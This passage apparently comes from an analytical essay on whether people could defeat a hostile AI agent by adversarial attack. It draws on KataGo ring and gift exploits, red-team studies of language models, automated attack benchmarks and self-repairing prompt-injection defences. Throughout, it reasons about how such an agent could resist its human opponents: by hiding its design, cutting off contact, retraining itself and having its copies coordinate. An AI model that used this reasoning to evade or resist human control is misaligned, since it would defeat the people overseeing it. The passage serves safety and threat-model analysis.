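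- They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network that looks at the whole board at once. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type might judge groups of stones too locally to understand large rings.

The first two defences worked well against the original adversary. New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
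|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, from an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

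In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. Training the adversary took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo. Training the separate adversary that beat the nine-round version took less than 5%.

More search reduced some of these win rates. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move instead of 4,096. The separately trained adversary's win rate against the nine-round version fell from 81% at 512 positions per move to 4% at 4,096. The original network had lost 97% of its games at 4,096, although to a different adversary. Search therefore seems to help much more once training has removed the worst flaws, as extra reasoning does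 in language models. This is encouraging for an agent that can retrain itself and add outside protection, but the last round's adversary still won 42% of the time against far more search.

In a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explained why the ring flaw is so persistent. Rings vary in size, in how well their stones connect, in whether the group inside can survive, and in many other ways, which together produce an enormous number of situations. These are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it trains on few of them, and what it learns from ordinary groups doesn't generalize well enough. An adversary probably finds only one or two of the resulting weaknesses, leaving many others undiscovered. The gift attack exploits an error only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily.

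Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and they suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computation. They also expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go. A hostile agent would also need a lot of computation, because it would have to find most of the attacks itself. If it waited for humans to reveal them, it would have to survive each one.

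### What would change in a real conflict

The Go attackers had advantages that people fighting a hostile agent might lack. They could play against a frozen copy for thousands of processor-days, and losing had no consequences. In a conflict, an attacker might get only a few attempts, and a failed one could reveal the plan or provoke retaliation. Human testers who attacked o1-preview at its highest reasoning setting needed about 23 attempts per success. An agent that cut off contact after the first suspicious message would stop most attacks of that kind, unless the attacker could practise somewhere else.

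A hostile agent could also hide its design and change it often. It makes sense to test a defence as if attackers know its design, but in a war people might not know it. A Go program has to respond to every move, whereas an agent could ignore most messages. It could therefore block many more harmless messages by mistake than a chatbot company could, as long as it still received the information it needed.

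How well this protection works depends mainly on whether attackers can get a current copy of the agent. If its developer still has the weights, attackers can practise on them in private as often as they like. If the agent has since retrained itself, the old copy may be much less useful.

Evidence from KataGo supports both points. After KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a patched version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against patched networks for about half as long as its original training, and it won 47% of 400 games against a patched version that used 4,096 visits. An attacker with only the old copy of KataGo would have entered a real contest with the strategy that lost all 50 games.

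Attackers without a copy of the target could try attacks developed against similar models. The ring adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a human professional would probably do worse. The team's Go expert did much better by understanding the attack and adapting it, and according to FAR.AI's essay began winning frequently against Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error. So people who understand why an exploit works may need far fewer attempts than an automated search does.

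A hostile AI might run as thousands of copies that share the same flaws, so an input that fooled one would probably fool many of the others at the same time. But the copies could warn each other and install the same repair, so attackers would do best to strike many at once. This is conjecture, since the Go experiments tested one opponent at a time.

An agent that acts in the world also has to read things that other people wrote, such as prices, news, software manuals or replies from people it had hired, and an attacker could write any of these. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that automatically attacks defences against prompt injection, found that CaMeL and a system called ROPE were the most robust. Both restrict where the data in each action may come from instead of trying to recognise hostile text. An attacker could still adapt to a detector trained on the benchmark's attacks.

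In a conflict, attackers can adapt to a hostile agent's defenses only if they can test their attack on its latest version. But the designs that held up best in these tests also restrict an agent most when it has to learn as it goes. A hostile agent could follow a fixed plan safely, or adapt to events and accept more risk of attack through what it reads. People could try to force it to adapt by making its fixed plans fail.

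### Whether greater ability would favour the agent

KataGo is far better than humans at Go but still has flaws that humans can exploit, which is direct evidence that robustness doesn't come automatically with ability. This is weaker evidence about a generally intelligent agent, which might notice that it was losing in a strange way and stop cooperating. KataGo couldn't think about its opponent's motives or decide to leave the game.

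Recent language models have also not become steadily harder to manipulate. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, but 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1. The success rate of attacks that use a single persuasive message rose from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1.

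Part of this rise occurred because Fable 5.1 gave attackers more answers to work with. It answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. Adjusting for the difference in answer rates removed much of the gap between the two models for attacks that search through many versions of a prompt, but the gap remained for the persuasive messages.

These models had to be useful to strangers. A hostile agent wouldn't, so it could refuse far more often, which this study suggests would help against some attacks. But its developer's safety training may have taught it to refuse harmful requests, and that skill may not help it recognise dangers to itself, such as a false report that leads it into a trap.

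Greater ability might help an agent more by letting it research defences than by making it inherently harder to attack. An agent that could test thousands of defences on copies of itself might find one that human researchers had missed. Its opponents could also use AI to look for attacks, so the outcome would depend on which side's research went faster.

### Automated attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defences on their own. It includes 51 working versions of real defences and 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches people to attack them. An agent received a defence's code and had to produce altered images that cut the defence's accuracy below half its normal level.

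An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. One based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the course defences and 21% of the real ones. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

Most of the failures on real defences came early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could attack, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Better programming would fix many of these problems, and both models are now far out of date. But the agents also never got around masked gradients, and doing so takes some understanding of why an attack is failing.

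Carlini and colleagues proposed the benchmark partly as an early warning that AI systems were becoming able to exploit other AI systems. A year later, in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented new attack methods. The agents had a library of existing methods, the results of earlier attempts, and a program that tested each new idea with a fixed amount of computation. Their methods outperformed more than 30 existing ones. One test targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safeguard model, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agents hadn't used during development. The new methods succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 50% for existing methods.

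Some methods that the agents had developed on unrelated models also worked against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, so attackers could prepare methods before they had the model they wanted to attack. But they would need that model's weights to use them, because all of these methods are white-box. The methods would therefore help outsiders much less against a hostile agent whose weights were secret.

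### Automated defenders

Agents can write defences too. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses simple rules and language-model checks to screen what an agent reads. When an attack gets through, another part of the system uses it as an example to write a new detection rule, then tests the rule on stored attacks and harmless text before installing it.

They tested the system on new prompt injections that look like ordinary business data, such as a contact record with a false address. Without new rules, attacks succeeded between 77% and 80% of the time against three agents. After the system wrote four rules based on its failures, the rate fell to about 39%. This is the closest thing yet to the self-repair described in the objection, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

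The system worked less well on attacks it hadn't seen. In another experiment, it received nine families of attacks one after another and learned from part of each. Its detection rate on the rest rose only from 16% to 30%. When it received all the missed attacks at once, it wrote no rules that passed its own tests.

Liang and colleagues also gave an attacker the four new rules and up to five attempts to rewrite each of 113 blocked attacks. The attacker got 38 past the rules. One more round of repair blocked all 38, but the false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. The attacker didn't get to respond to this repair, so the last result is a static test. If each further round also added 1.6 percentage points, the system would reject about 16% of harmless inputs after ten rounds. A hostile agent might accept that rate, at least until it started missing information it needed.

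In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), automated attackers and defenders adapted to each other for eight generations in simulations of a self-driving car and a walking robot. New attacks beat older defences, and the defenders then partly recovered, but some failures persisted. In the middle generations, the attackers began to target the new defence itself. Each robot had only one run, so the experiment can't show which side would usually win.

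These simulations could continue after a successful attack, but a hostile agent that lost control of its computers might never write the next rule. Repairs like those in CAITLYN need an example of the attack, so an agent would have to discover the exploit itself or survive its first use. People who knew of a serious flaw would therefore have a reason to keep it secret until using it once could end the conflict.
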